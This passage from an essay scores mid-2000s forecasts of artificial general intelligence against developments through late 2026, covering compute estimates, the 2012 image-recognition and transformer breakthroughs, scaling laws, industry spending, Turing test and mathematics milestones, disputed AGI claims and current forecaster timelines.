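By most of these estimates, the developers used far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up. Either their methods learn less from each operation than a brain does, or a thirty-year life is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped a child's brain before birth, and the table does not account for this. Language models are also trained on far more text than any person could read.

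The totals are a serious problem for the claim that hardware already sufficed in 2007. At its full 2005 speed, Blue Gene/L would have needed about 2,400 years to train GPT-4. The two largest AI data centres of 2026 could in principle do it together in under three hours. If AGI requires training on this scale, Minsky, Goertzel and Voss were wrong about hardware, even if the computers of their day could have run the finished program. They could still be right if somebody finds a method that learns with far fewer operations. If Moravec's low estimate is close to the truth, the human brain is evidence that such a method may exist.

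## How the forecasts fared and what produced the advance

By the end of 2026, the shortest forecasts from the mid-2000s had run out, and Kurzweil's first date was only three years away:

| Forecast | Due | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voss: his own company's AGI | 2009 to 2012 | Missed |
| Voss: AGI in under ten years | 2016, later 2017 | Missed |
| Goertzel: AGI from Novamente, with enough money | About 2011 | Untested |
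| Goertzel: AGI, with a concerted effort | 2020 | Untested, with some evidence against |
| Legg: roughly human-level AGI | 2025 most likely, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | Range still open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Goertzel: AGI by the brain route | About 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | Open |

De Garis's forecast of "this century" and Bainbridge's of 2085 are also unresolved. Forecasts that distant could already be wrong only if AGI has arrived, which some people now claim.

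### Expired, untested and open

Voss's forecast is the easiest to judge because he attached no conditions. When his ten years ended in September 2017, the most celebrated AI program played Go, and nobody had software that could learn an unfamiliar job as a person does. He had also claimed that building AGI required no new fundamental technology. Three months before his deadline, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of the leading systems of 2026. Someone may yet build AGI without it, but it was not among the technologies that Voss said were already available.

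Goertzel's forecast of 2020 is harder to score because it depended on a plan that nobody carried out. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) accept "if A, then B" as a valid kind of prediction, and they have a category for plans, which predict success if somebody takes a particular course of action. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel was still ending a talk in 2009 with an appeal for money and C++ programmers. The lack of human-level AI in 2020 therefore doesn't show whether his plan would have worked.

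AGI research did eventually get money, which provides some indirect evidence. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI started in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Neither had AGI by 2020, but Goertzel had allowed a funded field 14 years, which would run to the end of 2029 if counted from OpenAI's founding. His own design has also had a partial test. In December 2017 his SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. This was more than the $25 million in his 2010 budget, though SingularityNET also had to build an online marketplace for AI services. Three years later he was still looking for funds to finish the design. This evidence counts somewhat against his design and only slightly against his claim about the field.

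Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, a goal that people can check. Armstrong and Sotala use this prediction as an example that needs no rewording. In 2002 he made a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that have three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. Goertzel's prediction of 2040 for the brain route is also still undecided, although it looks too early for emulation.

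### Two small teams

The recent advance began with an image-recognition contest in 2012. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The program by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, got 15.3% wrong, while the next best team's program got 26.2% wrong.

The neural networks each had about 60 million adjustable numbers. During training, a network produced a label for a picture, and the training program compared it with the correct label and changed each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. Training one network took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, which cost about $500 each.

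So three people with cheap equipment could change the field, much as McCarthy and many of the AGI-09 respondents had expected. But they relied on labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li's group had collected by paying tens of thousands of online workers. Goertzel had not asked for that kind of spending.

Hardware was not much of an obstacle to this step. Training one network took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which Hall's top-end personal computer of 2007 could have done in about two months at full speed. A modestly funded laboratory could have produced the result several years earlier if it had had the pictures and known the method would work. This is probably the best evidence for Goertzel's view that neglect was holding AI back, although the program only recognised images.

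Eight researchers at Google developed the transformer in 2017 to improve machine translation. In the sentence "The parcel would not fit in the drawer, so Anna emptied it", a translator needs to know what "it" refers to. For each word, a transformer scores how relevant every other word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. For "it", a trained network might give "drawer" a weight of 0.8 and "parcel" 0.1. Earlier networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer in training can process all the words at once, and graphics chips are very good at this kind of parallel work. The largest model in their paper trained for three and a half days on eight chips.

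Neither team was trying to build AGI. Pennachin and Goertzel had expected work on separate problems to contribute little to AGI, but a design for translation also worked for conversation, programming and mathematics.

### What money did after 2017

In 2020 OpenAI trained a transformer called GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs, often after seeing only a few examples. The same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for how such models improve:

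prediction error ∝ (training computation)^−0.05

Ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computation. These gains are small but predictable. In 2007 nobody could tell a funder what another $10 million would achieve. By 2020 a company could estimate how much better its next model would predict text, though not which new abilities it would gain.

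Companies then spent far more on computing. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about a billion times as much computation as training the image network of 2012. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar could buy rose only about 16-fold for ordinary calculations, and perhaps a hundredfold for the less precise ones that AI developers use. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on cheaper computing, which alone would have produced far smaller models by now.

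In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) credits the advance to more text and bigger models, along with reinforcement learning, giving a model more time to work on each question, and software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. In March 2025 he argued that all of these would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

Spending is now far beyond anything the AGI researchers discussed. In 2026, after the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for the year at about $725 billion. The Manhattan Project cost a little over $30 billion in today's money, so these four companies planned to spend nearly that much every 15 days. The difference is smaller relative to the economy, since the project cost about 1% of one year's American output in the mid-1940s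 and $725 billion is a little over 2% of a year's output today. Much of the new spending also pays for data centres that run existing services rather than for research.

It is also about seven times the $100 billion a year that the AGI-09 interviewers asked people to imagine, or nearly five times after inflation. The respondents doubted that such a sum could produce breakthroughs, and they were largely right about those of 2012 and 2017. But they seem to have underestimated what money could achieve after those breakthroughs, even though most of it went to one family of methods, as several had feared.

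### How much neuroscience contributed

Neural networks came from brain research. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in a small part of the scene. Their finding inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's layered image-recognition network of 1980, from which the Toronto team's network descended. Reinforcement learning draws heavily on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards.

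Legg also deserves some credit. He expected machine-learning researchers to produce a substitute for the cortex by about 2019, and that is a fair description of what transformers began to provide for language, though not for movement.

However, most of these borrowed ideas were available well before 2005, so nobody had to wait for them. Neuroscientists have found no clear evidence that the brain adjusts its connections by the Toronto team's method, and the transformer came from translation research. Knowledge of the brain helped AI researchers choose a promising direction, but they made progress without the full account of the brain that the brain route required. Such an account might still matter for abilities that today's systems lack.

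### The four milestones of 2009

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the most thorough trial of the first AGI-09 milestone, the Turing test. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research site. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would choose the AI about half the time. The results come from 1,023 games:

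| System | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With those instructions, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 human more often than they did the actual people. They mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. They did better when they wrote something strange or tried to trick the system into dropping its instructions, but few thought to do so. They were also right more often when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. One AGI-09 respondent had foreseen that a machine could reveal itself by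 knowing too much.

This was a clear pass on a five-minute test, and it came 15 years before 2040, the median respondent's even-odds date. But the AGI-09 interviewers had an hour-long test in mind, and Kurzweil's bet requires an even longer one. The interrogators were also not very demanding, since they chose ELIZA over a real person in nearly a quarter of games. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a machine could pass the longer tests.

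AI systems passed the third-grade level long ago, at least on written tests. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school pupils. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists that score as gold-medal standard. Written exams don't test other things an eight-year-old can do, such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

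The strongest candidate for Nobel-quality work is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, this is as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now, because no human could read the whole proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution,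 had not recognised the proof by late November. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

It is less clear how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, so he is unlikely to have supplied all of it. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof would be a comparable achievement, and it meets the AGI-09 milestone for science if a human partner is allowed. Inc. Russia describes two physics results that researchers obtained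 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one on quantum gravity and one on particle physics, but other physicists have not yet settled how valuable they are.

The respondents disagreed most about the last milestone, superhuman intelligence, which is still disputed. After the proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an untrained eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes readers who objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. These objections are reasonable, but they don't address LeCun's point about robots. AI has shown superhuman ability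 in parts of mathematics, but not across all fields.

### Whether any system is AGI

The dispute about AGI became much more serious in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, which organises the conference series that began in Memphis, acknowledges that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) points out that the term's meaning has shifted since it was confined to technical papers.

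The best evidence for the claim is Astra's performance on a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments and has to work out the goal and rules without instructions. This is close to what Pennachin and Goertzel meant by general intelligence. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the organisation behind the test warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Astra did much worse on some tests of practical work, including 41.4% on AutomationBench.

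AI models look less capable when measured on real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own generous adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were more than 30 times as long.

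A system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle with half an hour of office work. This is probably partly because a computer can check a proof, so the system can try again until it succeeds, whereas an ordinary task often has unclear goals and nobody to check the answer. Naam similarly notes that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can score. Any new office clerk has to handle unclear tasks every day. The systems of 2026 clearly work across many domains, but it is much more doubtful that they do so as dependably as a person.

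### How well people have predicted AI

Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They found that experts contradicted one another widely and that their dates resembled those of non-experts and of past forecasters whose predictions had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of 2029 fell within that range, at 24 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

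AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison between experts and non-experts. It gives two reasons why published dates tend to be too early. People who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates less than ten years earlier than those who answer a survey. Groups that attract optimists, such as AGI researchers, give dates around twenty years earlier. Adding twenty years to Goertzel's 2020 and Voss's 2016 gives 2040 and 2036, neither of which has passed. Even this crude correction would have helped a funder in 2006.

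Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous predictions and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. The mid-2000s dispute partly fits these conclusions. Forecasts of computing power, based on a trend, did better than Voss's dates, based on his confidence in a design.

Experts have sometimes forecast AI progress well over short periods. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found their answers for the next few years astonishingly accurate, but found a second survey, in 2022, much less impressive.

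Recent forecasts have usually underestimated progress. Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thought readers would have done well to take their "six months" as six to 18 months. These leaders were more reliable than the founder Voss had been, but they were predicting the next step of a method that already worked.

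### Where forecasters stand now

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, continuously updates its estimates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in November, gives the earliest dates.

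| Forecasters | What they are dating | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in AI Impacts' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats most top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
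| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | An AI researcher so good that a company would rather dismiss its human ones | 2027 |

The two answers from AI researchers differ by 56 years, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Anyone quoting such a survey should say which question it asked. The first answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and then to 2042. The sample had 1,580 people, with a response rate of about 10%, and it probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert gave an 80% chance. The institute thinks recent test results show that this expert is substantially underestimating progress.

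The AI Futures Project has quickly shortened its timelines. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

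The main reason was a 5 November report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance that AI would speed up progress this much at under 4%. The group published its new dates in a hurry and could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong, so the revised figures also warrant some caution.

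Outsiders cannot check the report properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying that competitors could use it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when spending slows. AI systems are also starting to do the research that Goertzel wanted to hire people for, if METR is right.

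The group's earlier record suggests a smaller adjustment. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their best-known scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Zvi, who shares most of their worries, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

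Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, according to Inc. Russia. In 2009, his average predicted date for AGI was also 2028.
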